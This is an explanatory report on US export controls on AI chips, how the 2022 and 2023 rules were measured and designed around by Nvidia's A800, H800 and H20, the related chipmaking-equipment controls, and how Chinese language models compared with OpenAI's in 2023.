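# US chip export controls, Chinese frontier AI and Huawei's attempt to match the Nvidia H100

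## Why AI depends on chips, and how two chips are compared

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the chips that train and run the most capable AI models, and of the machines that make such chips. Under these export controls, a company needs a licence from the US government to sell a listed item to certain countries or firms, and the government often refuses. The best-known restricted chip is the H100, which the Californian company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. China's main alternative is the Ascend family, designed by Huawei, a telecommunications and electronics company based in Shenzhen.

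People debating the controls tend to treat three separate questions as one: how good a single Chinese chip is, how many such chips China can make, and how good Chinese companies' AI models are. The answers can differ greatly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, expects Huawei to make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, but expects those chips to provide less than 4% as much total computing power because each one is much less powerful.

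Huawei's output alone doesn't determine how much computing power Chinese developers have. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated that they had access to the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Chinese-designed chips supplied only about a third of that. The rest came from foreign chips that Chinese companies had bought legally, smuggled in, or rented in data centres abroad. Two companies with identical chips can still produce models of different quality, because better algorithms and data also improve a model.

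### What training and running a model demand of a chip

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers called weights. To run the model, a computer multiplies the weights by numbers that represent the text and adds up the results, billions of times. Chips like the H100 suit this work because they do thousands of multiplications at once.

Training sets the model's weights. The developer feeds the model huge quantities of text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the weights a little, again and again. For a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, this takes tens of thousands of chips. The usual limit is the chips' arithmetic speed rather than their memory speed, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The chips process so much text at once that they use each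 weight they fetch from memory in many calculations. They must also exchange results constantly, and at this scale they spend part of their time waiting for one another.

Running a trained model, called inference, has two stages. In prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once. In decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it must read the model's weights again, along with stored results from earlier in the conversation.

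Arithmetic speed mostly limits prefill, and memory bandwidth mostly limits decode, as a simplified example shows. A single H100 running a model of 70 billion one-byte weights can read 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory and perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Each token needs roughly two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, or 140 billion in all, which take about 0.07 milliseconds. Reading the weights takes about 21 milliseconds. In decode for one user, the chip must read all the weights for each token, so it spends about 300 times as long reading as calculating. In prefill, one reading of the weights serves every token in the prompt, so a 2,000-token prompt takes the same 21 milliseconds of reading but about 140 milliseconds of arithmetic.

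Operators reduce the problem in decode by answering many users at once, so that each reading of the weights serves many users. But every user's stored results take up memory, and in this example the weights leave only 10 of the H100's 80 gigabytes free. Nvidia's later H200 has the same processor and arithmetic rate as the H100, but has 141 gigabytes of memory and about 40% more bandwidth. According to Nvidia figures reported by IFP, the extra memory and bandwidth alone double the output on some language models.

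### The H100's specifications

The figures below, mostly from Nvidia's product page, describe the SXM version of the H100, which plugs into servers built for large jobs. Nvidia has also sold the H100 as a PCIe card, which its data sheet lists with about three quarters of the SXM version's arithmetic rate, 2 TB/s of memory bandwidth and slower links. Correct figures for "the H100" can therefore differ depending on the version.

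| Property | H100 (SXM version) |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic rate, 16-bit numbers (FP16) | about 989 trillion operations per second |
| Arithmetic rate, 8-bit numbers (FP8) | about 1,979 trillion operations per second |
| Arithmetic rate, 4-bit numbers (FP4) | none; the chip has no 4-bit arithmetic |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s |
| Links to other chips (NVLink) | 900 GB/s, both directions together |
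| Maximum power | 700 W |
| Manufacturing process | TSMC 4N |
| Processor die | 814 mm², 80 billion transistors |

An arithmetic rate means little without its number format. FP16, FP8 and FP4 store each number in 16, 8 and 4 bits. Halving the bits roughly doubles the rate but makes rounding coarser, so a developer can use fewer bits only if the model still works well enough. At the end of 2025, IFP knew of no flagship model trained in FP4.

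The H100 uses high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. Manufacturers stack memory dies (single pieces of silicon) and place the stack right beside the processor, connected to it by thousands of very short wires. The H100 has five stacks. A few specialist companies make most of the world's HBM, so a chip designer with a good processor but too little HBM cannot ship many fast chips.

No single chip can hold a frontier model, so the model must be split across many chips, and the links between them matter. Engineers call the group of chips on a system's fastest network a scale-up domain. For the H100, this is normally a server of eight chips. Data leaving the domain travels over a slower network. In Nvidia's later 72-chip racks, for example, bandwidth per chip falls ninefold once data leaves the rack.

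Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a real job achieves. It varies with the job, the network and above all the software, so the H100 has no single utilisation figure. Epoch AI cites measurements of a recent Nvidia rack in which each chip produced 1,920 tokens a second under one program for serving models and 9,228 under another, on the same hardware. Developers program Nvidia's chips through software called CUDA and Huawei's through CANN, which Epoch AI judges to be years behind CUDA, so two chips with equal peak rates may do quite different amounts of work.

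A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing. Nodes are named in nanometres, and a smaller number roughly means more transistors in the same area. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the H100's predecessor, the A100, on a 7-nanometre process and makes the H100 on a denser one from its 4-nanometre class. Yield is the share of manufactured chips that work, and it falls quickly as chips get larger. If defects fall at random, the chance that a die has none is about e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the die's area. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of phone-sized dies of 137 mm² work. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would. Far fewer of the large dies also fit on a wafer, so the factory would get about thirty working small dies for every working large one.

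The H100 has a large die. Nvidia designed it with 144 processing blocks and sells the SXM version with 132 of them active, a common practice that lets a manufacturer use dies with a few faults. A larger die makes each chip better but reduces the number of chips a factory can produce, and the loss from each extra square millimetre is greater at a less mature factory.

### Total processing power and H100-equivalents

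Regulators needed one number that would rank chips with different formats. The US measure is total processing power, or TPP; the legal text has "total processing performance". The formula, as set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

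MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies by 2 because data sheets count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so TPP is the data-sheet rate times the number of bits, added up over all the processing units on the chip. If a chip handles several formats, its TPP is the highest result.

For the H100, 989 × 16 is about 15,800. Nvidia (2021) lists the A100's 16-bit rate as 312 trillion, and 312 × 16 is 4,992, just over the threshold of 4,800 in the US rules. The 8-bit rates give the same results (for the H100, 1,979 × 8 is also about 15,800) because the rate on these chips doubles when the number of bits halves.

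To convert a chip to H100-equivalents, divide its TPP by the H100's. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and an H100 has 15,800, so one A100 is about 0.32 H100-equivalents and a thousand are roughly 320. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind many published totals, instead divides each chip's 8-bit rate by the H100's, which gives the same result for the A100.

For newer chips, the comparison with the H100 depends on which number format is used. Nvidia's B300, from 2025, performs about 4,500 trillion operations a second in FP8 and 13,500 trillion in FP4. It is equivalent to 2.3 H100s by FP8 rate and 3.4 by TPP, which uses the B300's FP4 rate because that gives the higher product of speed and bit length. Dividing the B300's FP4 rate by the H100's FP8 rate gives 6.8. All three calculations are arithmetically correct, but only the first compares the two chips on the same kind of operation.

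An H100-equivalent measures only a chip's peak arithmetic speed. It is a fair guide to how much training a stock of chips could support, but a poor guide to how many users the stock could serve. One thing it leaves out is memory. The H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, counts as about 0.15 of an H100, so the roughly 1.5 million that China bought add only 224,000 H100-equivalents to ChinaTalk's total. Yet Nvidia gave the H20 generous memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at serving a model to users. The measure also leaves out networking, so the H800, another chip for China, counts as a full H100 even though Nvidia had cut the speed of its links. It doesn't account for software either, which can make a fivefold difference on identical hardware.

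### How headline comparisons mislead

Chip comparisons are most often misleading because they mix number formats, which may not be deliberate. When Nvidia (2022) launched the H100, it advertised about six times the computing throughput of the A100, but it was comparing the H100's FP8 rate with the A100's FP16 rate. With FP16 for both chips, the improvement was 3.2 times. Mixing formats also distorts long-run trends. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) criticise Huang's law, a popular rule of thumb named after Nvidia's chief executive, for combining FP16 figures for old chips with FP4 figures for new ones. The rate of progress under Huang's law is nearly double the rate they find.

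Quoting the "sparse" rate also inflates a chip's peak figure. Nvidia's chips since the A100 can skip half the multiplications when at least two of every four consecutive values are zero, which doubles their peak rate. A developer who has not pruned the model into that pattern gets the ordinary, "dense" rate. Nvidia's H100 product page lists the sparse figures, 1,979 for FP16 and 3,958 for FP8, with an asterisk.

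The number 1,979 is especially easy to misread because it is both the H100's sparse 16-bit rate and its dense 8-bit rate. Multiplying it by 16 gives a TPP of about 31,700, twice the H100's true value. Comparing it with the dense 16-bit rate of an Ascend chip makes Huawei appear twice as far behind as it is. The US rules avoid this problem by counting only dense rates.

Comparisons of whole systems tend to overstate how good Huawei's chips are. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's NVL72 joins 72 chips in one. With more than five times as many chips, Huawei's system would be about 1.8 times as powerful even if each of its chips were only a third as powerful as Nvidia's. That may be an advantage for a customer with plenty of electricity and floor space, but it isn't evidence that Huawei's chip has caught up.

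The meaning of an advertised link speed also depends on the size of the system. In the 72-chip rack, all the chips can send data to one another at full speed at the same time. In the 8,192-chip system on Huawei's 2026 roadmap, the advertised speed is the rate at which each chip can send data into a shared network, and data may reach distant chips at a much lower rate.

Nvidia's claim that its Blackwell generation runs models 30 times faster than the H200 combines several of these effects. IFP attributed a factor of 2 to running Blackwell at FP4 and the H200 at FP8, and another 3.5 to testing Blackwell in a group of 72 chips and the H200 in groups of eight with slower connections between them. Adjusting for price reduced the advantage by a further factor of 2.5, to about 1.7 per dollar. IFP was warning against selling the H200 to China, and its case was stronger if the H200 performed well.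 Its networking adjustment is open to dispute because it assumes that buyers could join H200s into larger groups, with equipment that Nvidia no longer appears to sell. Industry experts told IFP that without that assumption, the H200 costs 2.5 to 5 times as much as Blackwell for typical large models.

Huawei's chips are also hard to compare because their specifications vary. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) gives 16-bit rates for the Ascend 910B of 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, a range partly explained by Huawei making several versions under one name. Published figures for the later 910C run from 780 to 800 trillion. Depending on the version, a 910B has 28% to 40% of an H100's arithmetic rate, before accounting for memory, links or software.

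## October 2022 to October 2023: the US chip rules and how Nvidia designed around them

Before 2022 the United States mostly restricted particular Chinese buyers. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which bars companies from supplying listed organisations with American goods without a licence. Huawei could still design its own chips and have TSMC make them in Taiwan. In May and August 2020 the department closed that route by extending the licence requirement to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American equipment or software. Every advanced factory used some, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. The rule devastated HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design subsidiary, and forced it out of the market for several years, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, Gregory Allen's October 2022 paper for the Center for Strategic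 and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

In 2015 the US government barred Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military research centres such as the National University of Defense Technology. Direct sales ended, but according to CSIS, shell companies kept buying the chips, and the university's newer supercomputers still ran on them. The rules of 7 October 2022 instead required a licence to sell the most powerful chips to anyone in China.

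### What the rules were for

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export rules. Its notice, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), gives the aim as "restricting the PRC's access to advanced computing for its military modernization", and for intelligence work and surveillance. The notice lists the uses that worried the government: designing nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speeding up military decisions and logistics, jamming and electronic warfare, and monitoring citizens. The department also wanted to make it harder for China to "both purchase and manufacture" advanced chips with military uses, according to the announcement quoted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), a summary by the law firm Thompson Hine.

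Three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had described a broader goal for advanced chips. The United States had previously tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" in key technologies, but now, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained* quotes the passage, and in it the export-control lawyer Kevin Wolf calls the speech transformational.

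Critics concluded that the real target was Chinese AI as a whole. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) argues that the controls grew out of "compute governance", the idea that governments can steer AI by restricting hardware, and that Washington turned this idea against China. It says the companies building China's best models are civilian, with little or no connection to the armed forces, and that American officials misunderstood "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of making commercial technology available to the military. Some analysts who did not share this objection to the policy described its aim in similar terms. *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), said the rules were "designed to freeze" advanced chip production and supercomputing in China, and Allen at CSIS described the policy as "strangling with an intent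 to kill".

The bureau's later statements partly support the critics. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the rules a year later, described the original controls as consistent with Sullivan's policy and named frontier AI models themselves as a concern because of their possible uses in warfare. But the military and broader purposes are compatible, because if the government can't tell which Chinese customers will pass chips or models to the military, it can only slow military AI by slowing AI in general. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how closely China's AI companies and its military are connected, and whether the military needs the best chips at all. On the second point, one commenter told the bureau that Chinese weapons mostly use older, domestically made chips. The bureau agreed that some do, but said that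 hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers that help design advanced weapons need advanced chips.

### The October 2022 test

The rule caught a chip only if it passed two thresholds at once.

The first threshold was for processing. An early version of TPP, again speed multiplied by bit length, had to be at least 4,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave two examples that reach the threshold exactly, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits.

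The second threshold was 600 gigabytes per second for the total rate at which a chip could exchange data with other chips, in both directions and over all its connections. Traffic between the processor and its working memory didn't count. The rule covered any chip "programmable to have" that speed, so a manufacturer couldn't avoid it with a software limit that the customer could remove.

Nvidia's A100 had a processing score of 4,992 and 600 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, so it narrowly met both thresholds. The H100 was well above both, with a score of about 15,800 and 900 GB/s. The government had already told Nvidia and its American rival AMD, in letters that became public at the start of September 2022, that they needed licences to sell such chips to China. Under the new rules, the bureau would review most applications with a "presumption of denial", which CSIS considered a ban in practice.

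The link threshold was meant to keep the rule narrow. As CSIS explained, fast links distinguish chips that work together in data centres from equally parallel chips that work alone, such as those in game consoles. But the rule covered only chips that met both thresholds, so a chip with slow enough links was exempt no matter how much computing power it had.

### The A800 and H800

Nvidia used that gap within weeks. It announced the A800 in November 2022 and the H800 the following March. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe them as basically identical to the A100 and H100 apart from the reductions for export. Both chips' NVLink connections run at 400 GB/s, compared with 600 for the A100 and 900 for the H100. Each chip also has a standard PCIe connection to the rest of the server, which brings the totals to about 464 GB/s for the A800 and 528 GB/s for the H800, both below the 600 GB/s threshold.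 Nvidia also cut the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need for precise simulations but AI developers hardly use. The 16-bit and 8-bit rates stayed the same.

Slower links can slow training when several chips share the work on one layer of a model. Each chip calculates part of the result, and the chips must exchange and add up these parts before continuing. Suppose the eight chips in a server share a layer of about 800 million weights and process 4,096 tokens at a time. One training step on that layer needs about 2.5 milliseconds of 16-bit arithmetic at the chips' peak rate. The chips must also combine their results four times, which takes about 1.0 millisecond in total over the H100's links and 2.3 over the H800's. If they can't calculate while they exchange data, the step takes about 3.5 milliseconds on H100s and 4.8 on H800s, or 37% longer.

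A skilled developer would lose less than that. Engineers can run calculation and communication at the same time, or divide the model so that fewer chips share each layer. Real chips also run below their peak arithmetic rate, so the delay from slow links is a smaller part of the total time. The cut affected only the links inside a server, not the slower network between servers, which large training runs also depend on. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reportedly trained on a few thousand H800s, wrote software to work around the slower links.

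After reviewing the controls for a year, the US Bureau of Industry and Security reached much the same conclusion. It found that some unrestricted chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the restricted ones. By then Chinese companies had bought many of these unrestricted chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a CSIS paper by Barath Harithas, puts sales of the A800 and H800 before the 2023 ban at 790,000.

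### The October 2023 rule: performance density

On 17 October 2023 the bureau replaced the test with one that has no link-speed threshold, so a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence however slow its links are. In one reply to commenters, the bureau said it "retains" the link parameter, but the new definition of restricted chips contains none. Commenters had complained that the industry had no agreed meaning for an "operation", so TPP now counts only multiply-and-add steps and uses the bit length of the numbers being multiplied.

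Removing the link test alone would have left another way out. A manufacturer could have sold several small chips, each just below 4,800, for the customer to connect. To prevent this, the bureau added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

Cutting a chip in half halves both its TPP and its area, so the density stays the same. To lower the density, a manufacturer must use more silicon for the same amount of computing, which raises the cost. The area includes only processor dies with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors, which manufacturers use at roughly 16 nanometres and below. It excludes memory stacks and silicon from older processes, so a designer can't lower the density by adding cheap older silicon.

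The rule has two tiers. The upper one covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The lower one covers weaker chips, and a company could ship these to China without a full licence if it notified the bureau and the government raised no objection within 25 days. Chips that manufacturers neither design nor market for data centres are exempt below a TPP of 4,800. For a data-centre chip, the Bureau of Industry and Security's thresholds leave only these ways to avoid both tiers:

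| TPP of the chip | Density it must stay below | Die area this requires |
|---|---|---|
| below 1,600 | no limit | any |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | 3.2 | more than 500 mm², rising to about 750 mm² |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 | more than 1,500 mm², rising to about 3,000 mm² |
| 4,800 or more | no way out | none |

Standard chipmaking machines can't print a die larger than about 860 mm², so a manufacturer could meet the third row's limits only by combining several large dies in one product. That product would need at least twice as much silicon per unit of computing as one in the second row. In practice, the strongest chip a company could freely sell to Chinese data centres had a TPP just under 2,400 and a die of about 750 mm² or more.

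The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and to companies with Chinese headquarters or parent companies, wherever they operated. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. It would presume approval of licence applications from most other buyers in the newly covered countries. Renting chips remotely was harder to restrict, and the bureau only asked for comments on how cloud providers might check their customers.

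The wider controls still depend on someone being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when it passes through a third country, and stop buyers from renting equivalent computing power or combining weaker chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the controls provide none of these abilities. The density threshold made combining weaker chips more expensive but did not address the other three problems.

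### The A100, H800 and H20 under both tests

The table applies the two tests to Nvidia's specifications. The density is the TPP divided by the area of the processor die.

| Chip | TPP | NVLink speed | Die area | Density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 826 mm² | 6.0 | restricted | restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 826 mm² | 6.0 | free | restricted |
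| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 814 mm² | 19.4 | restricted | restricted |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 GB/s | 814 mm² | 19.4 | free | restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | 814 mm² | 2.9 | free | free |

The A100's TPP of 4,992 is above the 4,800 limit, so it is restricted regardless of density. Its density (4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04) is also slightly above the 5.92 limit. The H800 has more than three times the permitted TPP and had been legal only because its links were slow.

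Nvidia designed the H20 for the new thresholds. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 296 trillion at 8 bits, and either figure gives a TPP of 2,368, about 1% below the 2,400 threshold. Nvidia kept the H100's large 814 mm² die but disabled most of its arithmetic capacity, which gave the H20 a density of 2.91, below the limit of 3.2. On a 600 mm² die, the same TPP would have given a density of 3.9, over the limit. Nvidia also made two smaller chips, the L20 and L2. The L20 has a TPP of about 1,900 and a density of about 3.1, just below the same density limit. The L2 has a TPP of about 1,550, just below the level at which density matters.

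Neither rule limited the speed of the memory attached to a chip, so Nvidia had no reason to reduce it. The H20 has six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, one more than the H100. This gives it 96 gigabytes of capacity and about 4.0 TB/s of bandwidth, compared with the H100's 80 gigabytes and 3.35 TB/s. Because the threshold for link speed no longer applied, Nvidia could also restore NVLink to its full 900 GB/s. The H20 does arithmetic much more slowly than the H800 it replaced, but its links are more than twice as fast.

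The H20 is therefore poor for training and for long prompts, but good for generating long answers. For the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example, an H20 needs about 17.5 milliseconds to read the weights when producing one token for one user, while an H100 needs 21. To process a 2,000-token prompt, the H20 needs about 950 milliseconds of arithmetic and the H100 about 140. Allowing sales of such a chip may have looked like a small concession in 2023, when attention was on the cost of training ever larger models. It became a larger one as developers built models that reason at length before they answer. A December 2024 rule restricted high-bandwidth memory, but only when it was sold separately from a processor. The H20's legal status changed several times from April 2025.

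Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated how much stricter the second rule was by comparing the highest TPP of any Nvidia data-centre chip up to 2025 with the highest that each rule would have allowed into China. The gap would have been 3.54 times under the 2022 test and was 23.6 times under the 2023 processing and density thresholds, which the government kept in its 2025 rules. Both figures depend on the 4-bit arithmetic of Nvidia's newest chips and measure only TPP, so they leave out the H20's main strengths. They still show how much the H800 had weakened the first rule.

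### The controls on chipmaking machines

A ban on chip sales alone might have helped Chinese chip designers. Nvidia had about 95% of AI chip sales in China, by an estimate CSIS cites, and designers such as Huawei and Cambricon had struggled to win enough customers to improve their products. A ban would give them those customers. Critics raised this objection in September 2022, when only the letters to Nvidia and AMD were public, and CSIS thought their reasoning was sound. In October, the United States addressed the problem with controls meant to stop Chinese designers from getting their chips made.

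One part of the rules covered factories outside China. The United States claimed authority over any chip above the thresholds made with certain American technology, as it had done with Huawei in 2020. TSMC and its competitors therefore needed a licence to make such chips for Chinese designers. For 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List, including supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii, the restriction also covered less powerful chips.

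The other part dealt with factories inside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security put certain advanced machines on its control list. It also required a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, that an exporter knew would help a Chinese factory make advanced chips. The thresholds were:

- processors with non-planar transistors, or from a process of 16 or 14 nanometres or below;
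- working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below;
- flash storage (NAND) with 128 layers or more.

A separate provision required American citizens, residents and companies to get a licence before supporting such factories, even if they shipped or serviced only foreign equipment. The bureau also restricted parts for Chinese companies trying to build their own chipmaking machines.

American companies lead in many kinds of chipmaking equipment, but not in lithography, the use of light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. The Dutch government had kept these machines out of China since 2019. ASML also leads in the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, ahead of Japan's Nikon. Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron make many of the machines that coat, etch and clean silicon. Without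 similar export controls in the Netherlands and Japan, Chinese factories could have replaced some American machines with Dutch and Japanese ones.

Japan and the Netherlands reluctantly agreed in early 2023 to impose their own controls, according to The Cairo Review. Japan's took effect on 23 July and covered 23 types of equipment. The Dutch rules followed on 1 September and required a licence for ASML's more advanced DUV machines, from the NXT:2000i upwards, and for some equipment that deposits thin layers of material. Neither government named China in its rules. In October 2023, on the same day as the new chip rule, the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued a second rule, on equipment, which also restricted some older ASML machines, such as the NXT:1980i, if they were bound for Chinese factories that made advanced chips.

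Japan's controls began more than nine months after the American ones, and the Dutch controls almost eleven, a delay that helped Chinese buyers. CNAS's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) asked whether Washington should have spent longer persuading its allies before it acted. The Bureau of Industry and Security defended acting at once, saying that even a six-month delay would have given Chinese companies time to buy key machines and stockpile parts. By the same reasoning, the months before the allied controls began also gave them that time. According to CSIS, Chinese factories had been buying far more equipment than they needed even before October 2022.

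The rules could be expected to have little effect at first, partly because of stockpiled machines and partly because Chinese engineers could do more with older machines than many experts thought possible. In 2022 SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, used older DUV machines to make 7-nanometre chips by printing each fine pattern in several coarser exposures. Each extra exposure takes time and can introduce defects, so the factory makes fewer good chips.

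Supporters expected the equipment controls to matter more than the chip ban in the long run. A smuggled or stockpiled chip adds a fixed amount of computing power, while a working factory adds more every month. Chipmaking machines also depend more than chips do on their makers, who supply spare parts and often keep engineers at the factory. Allen of CSIS considered equipment the most durable American advantage in the supply chain, since a Chinese replacement industry would have to repeat some seventy years of development. Harithas, also of CSIS, pointed to growing demand for chips. GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips to train, and a frontier model in 2030 might take millions. China could assemble enough chips for the largest training runs of the mid-2020s from stockpiles, smuggling and limited domestic production, but it would need much more manufacturing capacity for runs of the 2030 size. That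 argument depends on frontier models continuing to need rapidly growing numbers of chips.

History gives some reason to doubt that such an advantage lasts. Del Sozzo and colleagues compare the controls with Britain's failed attempt to keep its textile machinery from reaching the United States and continental Europe during the industrial revolution. Restrictions also give the target a strong reason to develop substitutes, and the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that its rules might create an opening for Chinese suppliers. But the comparison is weaker for EUV machines, which only one company had learned to make, using parts from hundreds of specialised suppliers. Even a temporary delay could achieve much of Sullivan's aim if it held China back during the years when AI was advancing fastest.

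## 2023: how far behind Chinese AI labs were, and how much the rules explain

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than eight weeks after the first chip rules, and its more capable model GPT-4 in March 2023. Chinese companies hurried to respond. Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, presented Ernie Bot two days after GPT-4 appeared. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, released its Qwen models, and Zhipu, a start-up with roots at Tsinghua University, worked on the ChatGLM family. According to figures from CCID Consulting relayed by BIIA, a business-information association, Chinese organisations launched some 130 large language models between 2019 and July 2023, 64 of them in 2023, though the count is a poor guide to the models' quality.

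### Chinese models before the rules

*Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, by the political scientists Ding and Xiao (2023), was the most detailed study from the time. They chose 26 large Chinese models, mainly for their size and training compute, and recorded who funded each one, what hardware it used and how it performed. They also interviewed researchers at leading labs and read Chinese online discussions. The models were released from 2020 to 2022, and 22 of them came out before October 2022, so the survey mostly describes Chinese AI before the controls.

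Ding and Xiao judged the best Chinese models "not far behind" Western ones because several had more weights than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and some did very well on English tests. Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 set a record on SuperGLUE, a test of language comprehension. Neither fact is strong evidence that the models were equal. Ding and Xiao note that DeepMind had shown that more training data can matter as much as more weights. They also caution readers about WuDao 2.0, which the press celebrated as a single model ten times the size of GPT-3. It was a series of models, and no paper clearly described the giant one.

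Training compute is a better guide to scale. The table measures it in petaFLOP/s-days. A petaFLOP/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second sustained for a day. The figures for the Chinese models and GPT-3 come from Ding and Xiao. Those for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are converted from estimates by Epoch AI, which calls the GPT-3.5 figure speculative.

| Model | Release | Training compute (petaFLOP/s-days) | Relative to GPT-3 |
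|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3,650 | 1 |
| PLUG (Alibaba) | April 2021 | 427 | 0.1 |
| PanGu-α (Huawei and partners) | April 2021 | 796 | 0.2 |
| Yuan 1.0 (Inspur) | October 2021 | 4,095 | 1.1 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan (Baidu and Peng Cheng Lab) | December 2021 | 3,634 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | November 2022 | about 30,000 | about 8 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | about 243,000 | about 67 |

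Chinese developers matched the scale of GPT-3 about a year and a half after its release, but GPT-4 took about 60 times as much computing as Yuan 1.0. Sihao Huang, a technology-policy researcher at RAND, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024 that OpenAI trained GPT-4 around the middle or end of 2022. The rules of October 2022 therefore can't have caused much of the difference in computing.

Some Chinese labs were already short of computing power in 2021. Huawei's team stopped training its largest PanGu-α model after 40 billion tokens, and Alibaba cut PLUG's planned 120 days of training to 35. Losing access to TSMC in 2020 may have contributed to Huawei's shortage, since the company trained PanGu-α on its own Ascend chips. Alibaba had planned to use Nvidia's A100s, which it could still buy freely.

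### How the chatbots of 2023 scored

In July 2023, *SuperCLUE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared chatbots on 600 open-ended questions in Chinese, half of them follow-ups to an earlier answer. GPT-4 rated each model's answer as better than, equal to or worse than the answer from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The table gives the percentage of answers that beat or tied with ChatGPT's, along with the percentage of correct answers on a separate multiple-choice test. The developers have long since replaced these models.

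| Model | All open questions | Follow-ups only | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94.6 | 94.9 | 70.7 |
| MiniMax | 57.9 | 47.3 | 60.7 |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | 50.5 | 41.7 | 56.7 |
| SparkDesk (iFlytek) | 48.9 | 32.6 | 55.7 |
| ChatGLM-130B (Tsinghua) | 42.5 | 30.1 | 57.2 |
| Ziya-13B (IDEA) | 22.0 | 14.1 | 56.7 |

Because ties count in a model's favour, a model exactly as good as ChatGPT would score above 50%. Ernie Bot was therefore probably a little worse than GPT-3.5, even in Chinese, and only MiniMax plausibly matched it. Unlike GPT-4, all the Chinese models did worse on follow-up questions. Most of these differences did not show up in multiple-choice tests, where Ziya-13B scored the same as Ernie Bot despite scoring less than half as high in open conversation. As the judge, GPT-4 may have favoured answers written in its own style, although Xu and colleagues found that human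 raters largely agreed with it.

Censorship also affected some results. In *CLEVA* (2023), another test that July, some questions set off Ernie Bot's safety filter and produced invalid answers, so its scores reflected the filter as well as the model.

Chinese models improved quickly in the second half of the year. *E-EVAL* (2024), a test on Chinese school subjects, compared GPT-4 with Baidu's Ernie Bot 4.0 and Alibaba's Qwen-72B. Alibaba reported training Qwen-72B on 3 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so Qwen-72B took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 15,000 petaFLOP/s-days. That is about half the estimate for GPT-3.5 and a sixteenth of the estimate for GPT-4. Baidu claimed that its chatbot equalled GPT-4 on certain benchmarks, but according to Huang, users found otherwise.

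### "Years, not months"

In June 2023 Ding and Xiao joined Helen Toner, a policy researcher then on OpenAI's board, to argue in *Foreign Affairs* that Americans were overestimating China. They wrote in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023) that China trailed by "years, not months" in large language models. Chinese researchers had told them the lag was at least two or three years. They pointed out that Baidu had shown only prerecorded examples at Ernie Bot's launch, and that the chatbot later struggled with basic maths and translation. They also thought that Chinese labs advanced largely by reproducing and adjusting foreign research, and would slow down if the leading labs abroad did.

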